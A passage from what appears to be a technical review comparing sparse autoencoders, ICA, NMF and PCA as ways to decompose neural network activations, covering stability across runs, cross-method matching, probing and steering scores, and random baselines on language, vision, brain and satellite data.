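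A synthetic experiment shows how this could happen. The researchers generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the atoms for the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Many sets of atoms can span the same plane, so training does not strongly favour the true ones.

This cannot be the whole explanation, even in the synthetic case. If 20 atoms were scattered around a plane, almost any direction in the plane would have one within 45 degrees, close enough to count as a match, so the reappearance rate would be near 1. Many of the learned atoms must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, mixing the plane's features with others. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not show that every unstable component in a real model arises from a shared subspace.

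### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the dictionary size alters the atoms more systematically than changing the seed does. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest atoms in the smallest SAE was only about 0.3. When this atom was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's, so the smallest SAE had missed information and not just divided it differently.

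Some of the 657 may reflect chance rather than size, because another SAE with 768 atoms would probably also differ from the first. But as the researchers moved from one size to the next, the error fell on average both when they added the new components to the smaller SAE and when they then replaced groups of old components with their counterparts.

Larger dictionaries also combine components, because training for sparsity favours using one atom instead of two. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can use six atoms, one for each colour and shape, but a larger one can have an atom for each of the nine combinations, such as a blue square.

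To test for this in GPT-2, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE, treating each atom as an activation. It approximated each one by combining about four of 2,304 new atoms. An atom for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The new atoms resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that the large SAE had combined simpler components. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the large SAE's atoms.

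ICA dictionaries are far smaller than those of most SAEs. Even two SAEs of such different sizes would differ in many of their components, so differences between ICA and SAE components cannot be attributed to the methods unless the dictionaries are matched in size.

### Attempts to make SAEs more stable

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small departures. On the image encoder DINOv2, the average cosine between matched atoms across runs rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93 for the relaxed version, while explained variance stayed at 89%.

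Some of this gain may come from the initialisation rather than the restriction. In their published code, each atom starts at one of the cluster centres instead of a random position. If the runs used the same centres, they also started from the same point, much like the Gemma Scope SAEs. The method may not transfer easily to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text.

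Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK SAE by allowing negative codes, adding a penalty that pushes atoms that are active together to be closer to perpendicular, and replacing the encoder with one that refines its codes over five steps. They call the versions with the penalty identifiable SAEs. The table gives the average cosine between matched atoms and the fraction of components active in either SAE that are active in both.

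| Design | Atoms, Pythia-160M | Active components, Pythia-160M | Atoms, DINOv2 | Active components, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative codes | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With the new encoder as well | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Negative codes produced the whole gain in atom stability. On Pythia-160M, they also raised the number of active components shared by two SAEs from about 23 out of 40 to about 31, but slightly increased reconstruction error. The penalty made the atoms slightly less stable and improved the overlap between active components only on DINOv2. The new encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but made the SAE less stable than the original.

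On synthetic data, the three changes together raised the average cosine from 0.61 to 0.999. But the true codes in that data were equally likely to be positive or negative. Because the TopK SAE's codes were non-negative, it would have needed two atoms for every feature, and it had only enough for one. The synthetic test was therefore unusually favourable to models that allow negative codes.

The two studies also give very different figures for an ordinary TopK SAE on DINOv2, 0.54 and 0.84. Fel and colleagues' SAE had about 200 active components (2,000 atoms, with 90% of the codes at zero), while Nelson and colleagues allowed 40. More active components usually mean less stability, so this probably explains part of the gap. Nelson and colleagues also found that stability depended heavily on training details, such as how they initialised the encoder, so choosing these well may matter as much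 as choosing a new design.

Pooling uses the variation between runs instead of trying to prevent it. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable components. Four source SAEs were enough to fill most of the dictionary with atoms that recurred often. However, the selection guarantees much of the improvement, because the researchers chose atoms that had already recurred. The further training made some of these atoms less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

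### Evidence for NMF and ICA

Fel and colleagues also measured the stability of two relatives of NMF on DINOv2. They left out ordinary NMF, which needs non-negative activations. Over four runs with 2,000 components, the average cosine between matched atoms was 0.925 for semi-NMF and 0.933 for convex NMF, which builds its atoms from weighted averages of activations. Both were far more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructed the activations less well, with semi-NMF explaining 67% of the variance and convex NMF 55%.

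High scores like these can be misleading, because atoms that resemble one another raise the score expected by chance. Almost a fifth of the semi-NMF atoms' total squared length lay along one direction, compared with less than 1% for the TopK SAE. Each NMF variant also contained at least one pair of almost identical atoms. The relaxed archetypal SAE was similarly concentrated, so its score of 0.93 may be misleading too.

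Stability also did not guarantee that a method found the right components. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and tested whether any single component could detect a given object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 83% for semi-NMF and 81% for both the TopK SAE and ICA, so semi-NMF's much greater stability brought almost no advantage. None of the three did very well, since always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set. The relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94%, so restricting its atoms seems to have improved accuracy as well as stability.

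For ICA, Liu and Han report only whether each component converged within a single fit. A component that converged could still come out differently from another starting point or on another sample of text.

In theory, repeated ICA fits should agree, because ICA has only one solution when its assumptions hold. In practice, some components would probably be less stable than others, since small differences in the sample could determine which nearly Gaussian directions ICA returns. Liu and Han also had to refit some layers with half as many components, which may have changed what the components represent, as changing the number of features does for SAEs.

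Researchers could run a simple test by fitting ICA to the same activations from several random starting rotations, then to activations from separate samples of text, and matching the components each time. This would give ICA's value of s in the formula √(s₁s₂). Without that value, a poor match between ICA and an SAE could be due to ICA's variation across runs or to a real difference between the methods.

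## How far the components of different methods coincide

Liu and Han make the most direct comparison of ICA and SAE components in language models. For each ICA component in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, they computed the highest absolute cosine similarity between its atom and any atom in a public SAE for the same layer. Most components had a moderate best match, some had a close one, and others had almost none. The median best-match similarity stayed moderate from early to late layers.

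### Nine sampled pairs

Liu and Han illustrate the range with nine ICA components from their human audit, which sampled 50 from each model. For each model, they chose the components whose best match to an SAE latent was lowest, median and highest. They also checked whether the matched latent was active on the token where the component was strongest, and how it ranked among the SAE's latents there.

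| Model | Match | Label of the ICA component | Cosine | SAE latent on the same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | lowest | Water, Removed | 0.10 | inactive |
| GPT-2 Small | median | After | 0.44 | rank 1 |
| GPT-2 Small | highest | Conditional repetition | 0.75 | rank 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | lowest | 71 in No. | 0.09 | inactive |
| Gemma 2 2B | median | Accusation of bad behavior | 0.43 | rank 33 |
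| Gemma 2 2B | highest | Female-centered narrative | 0.73 | rank 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | lowest | Certain name | 0.08 | inactive |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | median | none | 0.42 | rank 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | highest | none | 0.68 | rank 3 |

About half of the sampled components had no SAE atom within roughly 64 degrees, and none of the 50 from Qwen reached the usual threshold of 0.7. SAEs agree with each other much better. In the 96 GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, about half of the components reappeared almost every time.

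The weakest matches are no better than chance, which would typically give about 0.15 for GPT-2 Small and 0.09 for Gemma.

The lowest GPT-2 match is below the chance level, which suggests that the SAE's atoms cluster in some parts of the space and leave others emptier than random atoms would. Accidental matches must be closer in the crowded parts, so 0.15 is probably too low a baseline for the medium cases. If the clustering is strong, chance alone could produce matches close to the median.

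Liu and Han report no baseline for these cosines. A simple baseline would replace ICA's final rotation with a random rotation of the whitened data. The resulting atoms would tend towards high-variance directions, as ICA's do, but nothing else would make them match an SAE's atoms.

### Why the typical match is only moderate

Run-to-run variation probably can't explain such low matches. If the GPT-2 SAE were as stable as those of Song and colleagues, with an average cosine of 0.80 across runs, ICA's average would have to be only about 0.24 for random variation alone to produce a median of 0.44 between the methods. Nobody has measured ICA's stability on these models, but a value that low would mean its components were mostly unreliable.

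The difference in size is a more likely cause, since the SAE for GPT-2 Small has about 40 times as many components as ICA. An ICA atom that combined five perpendicular SAE atoms in equal amounts would have a cosine of 0.45 with each, close to the observed median. Liu and Han compared each ICA atom only with single SAE atoms, so they could not tell whether it was such a combination or a direction that the SAE lacks. Matching ICA with an SAE of 768 atoms, like the smallest one that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, would remove the difference.

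ICA and SAEs may also divide the same region of activation space in different ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found this when comparing different SAEs. It used optimal transport, which pairs two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and found no clear alignment between the SAEs' individual features. But on inputs that varied continuously along one property, such as hue, each SAE's features jointly formed a coordinate system, and these systems were highly consistent across SAEs. If the same is true of ICA and SAEs, which nobody seems to have tested, cosines between single atoms underestimate how much the methods agree.

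### Activity on the same tokens

All six SAE latents with a medium or close match were active on the token where the ICA component was strongest, and the three with the weakest matches were inactive. An SAE typically activates well under 1% of its latents on a token, so this result is very unlikely to be luck. However, the choice of token favours agreement, because the activation there contains an unusually large amount of the ICA atom, which raises the activation's overlap with every SAE atom that points in a similar direction. Correlating the codes over many tokens would be a fairer test.

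The "After" component shows that codes can agree better than atoms do. The cosine between the ICA and SAE atoms is only 0.44, yet the matched SAE latent was more active on the word "after" than any other latent. The way ICA determines its atoms may explain this. ICA codes are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, so each atom equals the average of the centred activations, weighted by the component's code. The atom therefore includes whatever tends to accompany the word, while an SAE may assign some of that to other latents.

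Labels are a poor guide to whether two components match. Neuronpedia's label for the SAE latent closest to the component labelled "Female-centered narrative" describes positive affirmations and encouragement, so a reader comparing labels would think the two were unrelated. Liu and Han tested the latent on short sentences about a person's interests. Its activity was 99.5 for a woman who likes books, travel and beauty, 77.0 after they changed the subject to a man, and 40.75 for a man who likes cars, football and video games. They conclude that the latent is closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement. But changing the interests reduced its activity more than changing the gender did, so their label may also be too simple.

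A component can match closely across the two methods and still be hard to understand. The experts could not label the Qwen component with the highest match in the sample.

Liu and Han also compared the methods' responses over whole sentences. They gave GPT-2 Small a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash for the weekend. They selected the strongest ICA component and the strongest SAE latent at each token, then plotted each one across the sentence. The SAE latents mostly peaked on one token or a few adjacent tokens. Several ICA components changed more gradually, and some followed the financial context through "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

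Two components from layer 6 illustrate such a pattern. One, labelled as financial, was active around these words but stayed near zero in a sentence about a student at a library. The other responded to the phrase "arrived at the library to study" and to a description of a woman waiting in line to deposit her check. It seems to respond to descriptions of going somewhere for a purpose, which a label based on a single word would not capture.

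This difference between ICA and SAEs may come more from the methods than from the directions they find. An SAE sets small codes to zero and ICA does not, so SAE responses would look more abrupt even if the atoms were identical. Components also tend to be broader when the dictionary is small. Applying the same threshold to both sets of codes, with dictionaries of equal size, would show how much of the difference remains.

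### Missing comparisons with NMF

A limited literature search found no study that matches the components of dictionary learning, ICA and NMF on one layer of a language model, and none that matches semi-NMF components with SAE latents. Barez and colleagues describe systematic large-scale comparisons between semi-NMF and SAEs as limited.

Besides using public SAEs, Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 latents on the same MLP activations to which they fitted 100 semi-NMF components. The two sets of atoms had the same coordinates and came from the same text, so the researchers could have matched them directly. Instead, they scored how well each method's components detected and steered concepts. They remark in an appendix that unsupervised methods generally discover different features, but they do not measure the difference.

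A poor match there could also have been due to poor SAEs. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and found it hard to choose good settings. Weak sparsity made the latents active too often, and strong sparsity left many of them dead. They attribute this difficulty partly to the small dataset.

*DUNE* (2026), a paper on separating the several meanings of polysemantic neurons, describes a setting that would suit a comparison of larger dictionaries. It fits PCA, semi-NMF and SAEs to a layer with non-negative activations and evaluates them with the same measures of reconstruction and of individual units. The semi-NMF dictionary has eight atoms per dimension and an L1 penalty on its codes. Its objective is therefore close to that of a ReLU SAE, so matching their atoms would mainly show how much the SAE's encoder and training procedure affect the result. Memory limits restricted the semi-NMF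 fit to 400,000 tokens, so the comparison would also need to use the same training data for each method.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) applied all three methods, as well as PCA and k-means, to one layer of the image classifier ResNet50. For each component, they measured how much its most activating images resembled one another. This gives each method an interpretability score, but two methods could have similar scores and entirely different components.

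### Pooling methods on human brain responses

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on whether the methods find different features. It applied PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs to fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom had looked at about 10,000 photographs, and decomposed each visual region of the brain separately. The rows of the data matrix were responses to images, and the columns were small volumes of brain tissue instead of artificial neurons. The methods may behave differently on such data, so the results do not carry over directly to language models.

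To enlarge the dataset, the researchers used a neural network to predict how each person's brain would respond to about 120,000 more images. They used language models to list about 1,300 visual concepts, such as "open mouth", and a vision-language model to mark which concepts applied to each image. A component's score for a concept was the share of its most activating images that showed the concept, adjusted for how common the concept was. A method counted as explaining a concept if at least one of its components scored above 0.5.

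Wasserman and colleagues then pooled the components of two methods and recounted the explained concepts. They expressed the gain relative to the better method alone. Pooling two runs of the same method with different seeds gives a baseline for run-to-run variation.

| Pooled components | Gain in explained concepts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SAE and ICA | 2.1 |
| Two runs of the SAE | 0.7 |
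| ICA and NMF | 0.5–0.6 |
| Two runs of ICA | 0.2 |
| SAE and NMF | 0.1 |
| Two runs of NMF | 0.0 |

Pooling SAE and ICA components added about 27 concepts, three times as many as adding a second SAE run. This suggests that the two methods found partly different concepts, and that they differed more than two runs with different seeds would. NMF added almost nothing to the SAE, but it added more to ICA than a second ICA run did. On its own, NMF explained only 61 concepts on average across the eight people, compared with 207 for ICA and 219 for the SAE.

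The gain from pooling SAE and ICA depends on the predicted responses. When the researchers used only measured responses throughout, ICA explained 11 concepts, the SAE 104 and the two together 105. In another test, they fitted the components to all the data but scored them on only the measured responses. ICA explained 10.4% of the concepts alone and 9.8% with the SAE. Pooling can lower the figure because the researchers chose the best component for each concept on half of the images and scored it on the other half.

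There are two plausible reasons for this. The predicted responses come from an artificial network, so ICA and the SAE may have found different patterns in that network's predictions and not in the brain. Alternatively, there may be too little measured data to reveal a real gain. Each person's score on measured responses uses only the top 0.2% of half the photographs, which is about ten images per component.

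The SAE and ICA explained similar numbers of concepts, but after removing near-duplicates, Wasserman and colleagues counted about 9,000 interpretable components from the SAE and 226 from ICA. Many SAE components must therefore have represented the same concepts as others, at least at the level of detail in the list of concepts. Because the comparison uses concepts, it cannot show whether an ICA component and an SAE component for the same concept have similar atoms. The SAE's atoms looked more compact on the surface of the brain than ICA's, even though the SAE had no information about where each volume of tissue was.

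### Brain maps and health sensors

Xie and colleagues, who found that sparse coding predicted a person's activity best and NMF worst, also looked at the components' brain maps. In a representative person, most methods clearly isolated a network of visual areas, while NMF's versions were hard to recognise. They judged this by eye for one prominent pattern, which any reasonable method might find, so it is little evidence about the weaker components.

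Their accuracy figures also show that two algorithms from the same family can differ considerably. With 50 components and a support vector machine, accuracy was 75% for both sparse coding methods, 73% for FastICA, 59% for Infomax, and 60% and 66% for the two NMF algorithms. The gap between the two ICA algorithms was as large as any gap between ICA and NMF. When a study compares only one algorithm from each family, it is easy to mistake a property of the algorithm for a property of the family.

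*Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues, 2026) matched components between networks instead of between methods. It used three networks trained on data from wearable sensors, two on pulse signals and one on movement, each of which represented a person as a list of 256 numbers. It applied PCA, ICA and NMF to these lists, then matched each method's components between networks by how strongly their codes correlated across people.

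Between a pulse network and the movement network, ICA's few best matches were the strongest, but its correlations dropped quickly after those. NMF's matches were more even in strength. The area under the curve of ranked correlations, which is in effect the average correlation, was 0.39 for NMF and 0.21 for ICA. ICA's average was below the 0.32 obtained by matching the networks' original coordinates.

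These averages do not show that NMF recovered more of what the networks have in common. ICA's codes are uncorrelated with one another, so a component in one network that correlates at 0.9 with one ICA component in the other can correlate at most at 0.44 with any of the rest. NMF's codes and the original coordinates can correlate with one another, so a single strong pattern present in many of them can raise the correlations of many matches at once.

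The differences between the methods almost disappeared when Katuwal and colleagues replaced one-to-one matching with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted combinations of components that correlate best between two networks. For every method, the highest correlations were about 0.99. They expected this, because CCA can undo any mixing introduced by a linear method. PCA and ICA codes, for example, are different linear combinations of the same 256 numbers, so with a full set of components CCA must give the same result for both. The high correlations are evidence that the networks share information about people's bodies, but they would be just as high if PCA and ICA had no components in common.

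## Interpretability, probing and steering scores, and what random baselines reach

Few studies directly match the components that different methods find. Many more score each method on whether its components have a clear meaning, predict something about the input or change the network's output in a predictable way. These scores influence which method researchers choose, but they are weaker evidence that the components are features of the network, because random components can also score well.

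### Automated labels

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues tested sparse coding against PCA, ICA, individual neurons and random directions on Pythia-70M. They used a scoring procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons. They gave GPT-4 five text fragments that strongly activated a component, and it generated a label, such as "legal terminology". GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the component's activity on ten other fragments, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

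In an MLP layer, sparse coding scored higher than every alternative. PCA and ICA did no better than individual neurons, although roughly the first 30 principal components were easy to label. In the residual stream, sparse coding scored no higher than neurons on all ten text fragments together, but it scored higher on the strongly active fragments alone and on the random ones alone. This is because some neurons stay highly active throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers, so a label can predict which fragments activate them without explaining any of the variation within those fragments.

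The test also suited codes that are usually zero. The sparse coding components had a threshold that removed weak activity, and without it their labels were almost useless for predicting activity on the random fragments. ICA's codes had no threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues did not report a version of ICA with one. Adding a similar threshold to random directions did not noticeably raise their scores on the ten fragments, so the threshold cannot fully explain sparse coding's advantage.

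In 2026, Liu and Han objected that this ICA baseline came from an unmodified FastICA routine in scikit-learn, a standard software library. The objection is reasonable because standard FastICA has convergence problems. But they did not repeat the automated test with their own fits, so it is still unknown how a well-fitted ICA would have scored. Shafran and colleagues cited the 2023 result, together with a more recent benchmark, as their reason for leaving PCA and ICA out of their steering tests.

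### Probing with a few components

Liu and Han instead evaluated ICA on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025. One of these, sparse probing, measures how well a few components predict a text's class. For a class such as world news, the benchmark averages each component's codes over each article. It then selects the k components whose averages differ most between world news and other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those k averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new articles.

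The tests covered eight datasets and two layers in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. ICA was competitive with public SAEs that had far larger dictionaries, and consistently more accurate than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a sparse coding method that needs little training. On Gemma, ICA was more accurate than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to their first atoms, so its small dictionary alone does not explain its accuracy.

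The comparison with PCA is the easiest to interpret. With a full set of components, PCA and ICA codes carry the same information, so ICA's advantage with a few components means it concentrates information about these classes in fewer directions. This makes ICA useful for finding that information, but the network may not use the same directions.

Averaging over whole articles may also help ICA, because some of its components follow a subject across many words and are well suited to classifying documents. The ranking could differ on a test that required locating a particular word.

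### Removing components

Another SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few components affects one class without affecting the others. The benchmark trains a classifier for each class, then zeroes the N components most associated with one class. A method scores well if this affects the classifier for that class much more than the other classifiers.

ICA scored higher than the public SAEs in all three models when N was small or moderate. With more components removed, the SAEs became competitive and sometimes did better. Liu and Han attribute this shift to dictionary size. They split each ICA component into a positive and a negative side, which gives 1,536 sides in GPT-2 Small. Removing 100 sides takes out 6.5% of the dictionary, while removing 100 latents from an SAE with 32,768 takes out 0.3%.

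The difference in size could also explain ICA's lead when N is small. Suppose an SAE has ten latents for world news, one for each region, and ICA has a single component that covers all ten. Removing the ICA component then removes the whole subject, while removing one SAE latent removes only one region. ICA would win at N = 1 because its components are broader, even if the SAE's latents matched the network's features better. A fairer comparison would use dictionaries of the same size, or remove the same amount of variance with each method.

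Liu and Han advise against relying on this test alone. They cite a 2026 audit by David Chanin, *Are sparse autoencoder benchmarks reliable?*, which warns that the test's results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

### Detecting and steering concepts with semi-NMF

Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with the public SAEs for MLP outputs in Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, and with their own 100-latent SAEs.

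Their detection test began with a label for each component. GPT-4o-mini wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five on unrelated subjects. For each sentence, the researchers found the token whose activation had the highest cosine similarity to the component's atom. They averaged these values over each group of sentences and computed

S = log(average for fitting sentences / average for unrelated sentences)

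A score of zero means the component does not distinguish the two groups. More than 75% of the semi-NMF components had positive scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 2.99 at the first layer, 0.81 at layer 12 and 0.48 at the last layer. With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6. The separation was therefore strong at the first layer but modest at the other two.

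Semi-NMF scored about as well as or better than the public SAEs, and clearly better than the small SAEs. The labels may account for some of this, because the descriptions of the public SAE latents came from Neuronpedia, while Shafran and colleagues labelled the semi-NMF components with their own procedure. They suggest that semi-NMF's codes made its components easier to label accurately. The test also leaves out the thresholds that make SAE codes selective, because it uses only the cosine with a direction.

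The steering test measured whether strengthening a component made the model write about the labelled concept. The researchers added the component's atom to the model's activations while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per component. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept and, separately, on fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings for the best combination of strength and sign. The supervised baseline was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation for 72 neutral sentences from the average for 72 sentences about the concept.

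Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs at every layer tested and often equalled or exceeded difference-in-means, even though difference-in-means is supervised and had examples of each concept. The absolute scores were low. In Llama, semi-NMF averaged 0.10 out of a possible 2 at the first layer and 0.45 at layer 23, its best layer. The standard deviation at layer 23 was 0.32, so scores varied widely between components. To check GPT-4o-mini's ratings, people scored 50 of the same examples, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.8.

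Each unsupervised method steered towards its own concepts, and some concepts are easier to express than others. The semi-NMF components came from sentences about a few chosen concepts. The 100 public SAE latents were a random sample from a much larger dictionary, so many may have been too specific to fit naturally after "I think that".

The labels for later layers also make the steering test somewhat circular. Shafran and colleagues based them on the tokens that each component's atom makes most or least likely, then tested whether adding the atom produced text that fitted the label. A random direction also makes some tokens more likely, so steering along it would promote the same tokens its label would be based on. GPT-4o-mini might find no coherent theme in those tokens, but without random directions as a control, we cannot tell how much of the score comes from this circularity.

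### Predicting a classifier's decisions

A good explanation should help a reader predict what a network will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations this way, with a language model as the reader. It applied NMF, ICA, PCA, SAEs and singular value decomposition (SVD) to text classifiers based on DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3 8B. The classifiers identified people's professions from short biographies, the sentiment of film reviews and the emotion in tweets.

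The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a list of the components that mattered most for each class, usually described by the words that activated them most strongly. In some versions, they also gave it examples of the classifier's decisions. GPT-4o-mini then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts. Because NMF needs non-negative activations, the researchers also fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT and T5 whose final activations were never negative.

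The table ranks the methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions, where 1 is best. "Neurons" means the explanation used individual neurons instead of components.

| Classifier | NMF | SAE | ICA | Neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT, non-negative | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
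| T5, non-negative | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

NMF ranked first overall, with SAEs and ICA tied for second. PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. The ranks do not show how large the differences were.

NMF may have done well partly because the classifiers were modified. Individual neurons ranked fourth on the original DistilBERT and T5, but first and second on the non-negative versions. Keeping activations non-negative gives the neuron axes a special role, as a ReLU does, which may have made both neurons and NMF components easier to understand. The result therefore supports using NMF on networks that already have non-negative activations, but it is much weaker evidence that NMF would give better explanations of an ordinary residual stream.

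Poché and colleagues think they probably underestimated SAEs, because theirs lacked recent improvements. When they kept the real class names, explanations did not clearly help, and GPT-4o-mini seemed to rely on its knowledge of the task. Explanations clearly helped only when they replaced the names with codes such as "Class_0". In a smaller set of tests on the non-negative classifiers, with two Gemini models as readers, NMF again ranked first, and individual neurons ranked above ICA.

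### Random atoms and random networks

Only one of these comparisons, from 2023, included random directions. A stricter control for SAEs is the frozen-decoder baseline, which keeps the atoms random and trains only the encoder. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) cites a study of language models in which SAEs trained this way nearly matched fully trained ones on common interpretability metrics.

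This is possible because a label describes when a component is active, which depends on the encoder. An encoder trained with random atoms can still learn to respond to regular patterns in the activations. A good label is therefore evidence about a component's codes, but only weak evidence about its atom. Benson and colleagues call an SAE with random atoms uninterpretable because it has not learned a dictionary. That claim seems too strong when applied to the codes, which may follow a real pattern in the input even if the atom has no meaning.

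They also cite Thomas Heap and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers score about as well as SAEs trained on normal ones. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but it still receives a different vector for each token, and later layers preserve some of that difference. A component active on a single word could therefore exist in either network and would be easy to label in both.

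The same control would be useful for ICA. In the human audit of ICA components, the largest group responded mainly to particular words. A direction that separates one word from all others is strongly non-Gaussian, so ICA could plausibly find many such directions in a random transformer. Comparing the labels from trained and random networks would show how many of ICA's interpretable components depend on what the network has learned.

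Stability across runs may distinguish trained models from random ones better than labels do. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable SAE components in a GPT-2 model with random weights, compared with about half in the trained model. The random model's components could still be easy to label, since each run could return different components that are all easy to label.

### Satellite embeddings

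Benson and colleagues made an unusual comparison, testing PCA, ICA and NMF alongside both trained and random SAE atoms. They used two public sets of Earth embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from satellite images of a place. AlphaEarth has 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land, and Tessera has 128. Their main SAEs had 1,024 atoms, with about 16 active per square.

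They measured how specific the components were by comparing them with maps of land cover, soil and terrain. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. They scored each pair of component and class by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the component is more active on a random square of the class than on a random square outside it. A component could also match a class by being less active there. A component matched a group if its score reached 0.65 for at least one class in the group.

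By this measure, 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's components on AlphaEarth matched at most one group, compared with 89% when the atoms were random. Both sets of components look far more specific than the original coordinates, which matched a median of 12 groups each, and the principal components, which matched a median of 9.

Sparsity explains this result. Suppose a component is active on a share p of the squares in a class and never outside it. A random square in the class then ranks higher than one outside with probability p, and the two tie with probability 1 − p. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of

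p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

This reaches 0.65 only if p is at least 0.3. With 16 of 1,024 components active at a time, the average component is active on 1.6% of squares, so most cannot match any group. 80% of the Matryoshka SAE's components matched no group, and only 8% matched exactly one. A component that matches no group counts as specific, although it may have no meaning.

Training made a much larger difference to reconstruction. The table gives the share of variance each method explained on AlphaEarth with 16 components. The last column shows how many of 159 map classes were detected with an AUROC of 0.60 or more by at least one component from the method's full set.

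| Method | Variance explained | Classes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.325 | 151 |
| PCA | 0.696 | 153 |
| ICA | 0.696 | 149 |
| NMF | 0.684 | 139 |
| SAE with random atoms | 0.775 | 129 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 | 0.934 | 111 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.973 | 140 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.970 | 146 |

The BatchTopK SAE left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the SAE with random atoms. Learned atoms therefore reconstruct the embeddings far better than random ones, even though the two score almost the same on specificity.

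The gap between SAEs and the classical methods exists partly because an SAE could use a different 16 of its 1,024 atoms for each square, while PCA, ICA and NMF had to use the same 16 components for every square. When Benson and colleagues let PCA keep the 16 largest codes for each square, it explained 88% of the variance, which closed about two thirds of the gap. PCA and ICA have the same score because ICA only finds new directions within the space spanned by the leading principal components, so the test does not show whether ICA's directions are better than PCA's.

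NMF was also at a disadvantage because the embeddings contain negative numbers. The researchers had to shift the embeddings, which weakens the non-negativity constraint. The result is therefore weak evidence of how NMF performs on naturally non-negative data.

The number of detected classes gives a different ranking. PCA and the original coordinates detected more classes than any SAE. The BatchTopK SAE detected 11 more classes than the SAE with random atoms. The ReLU SAE detected fewer than the SAE with random atoms, even though it reconstructed the embeddings much better. These are single runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

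The researchers also tried a monosemanticity score from earlier work, which measures the similarity of the images on which a component is active. A component that is equally active on every image would score 0.262 on AlphaEarth. PCA and ICA averaged exactly 0.262, while the SAE with random atoms averaged 0.437 and the trained SAEs between 0.463 and 0.472. Random atoms thus achieved 83–87% of the trained SAEs' improvement over 0.262. The classical methods probably score so low because their codes are rarely at their minimum, so nearly every image contributes to a component's average. This would lower ICA's score even if the images that most strongly activated each component were all alike.

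These results do not depend on the small size of the AlphaEarth embeddings. Benson and colleagues also trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and about 192 active components on OlmoEarth, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, as do the activations of GPT-2 Small. The trained SAE left 13% of the variance unexplained and the SAE with random atoms left 40%, yet 94% of the trained SAE's components and 92% of the random SAE's components matched at most one group.

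### What learned atoms add

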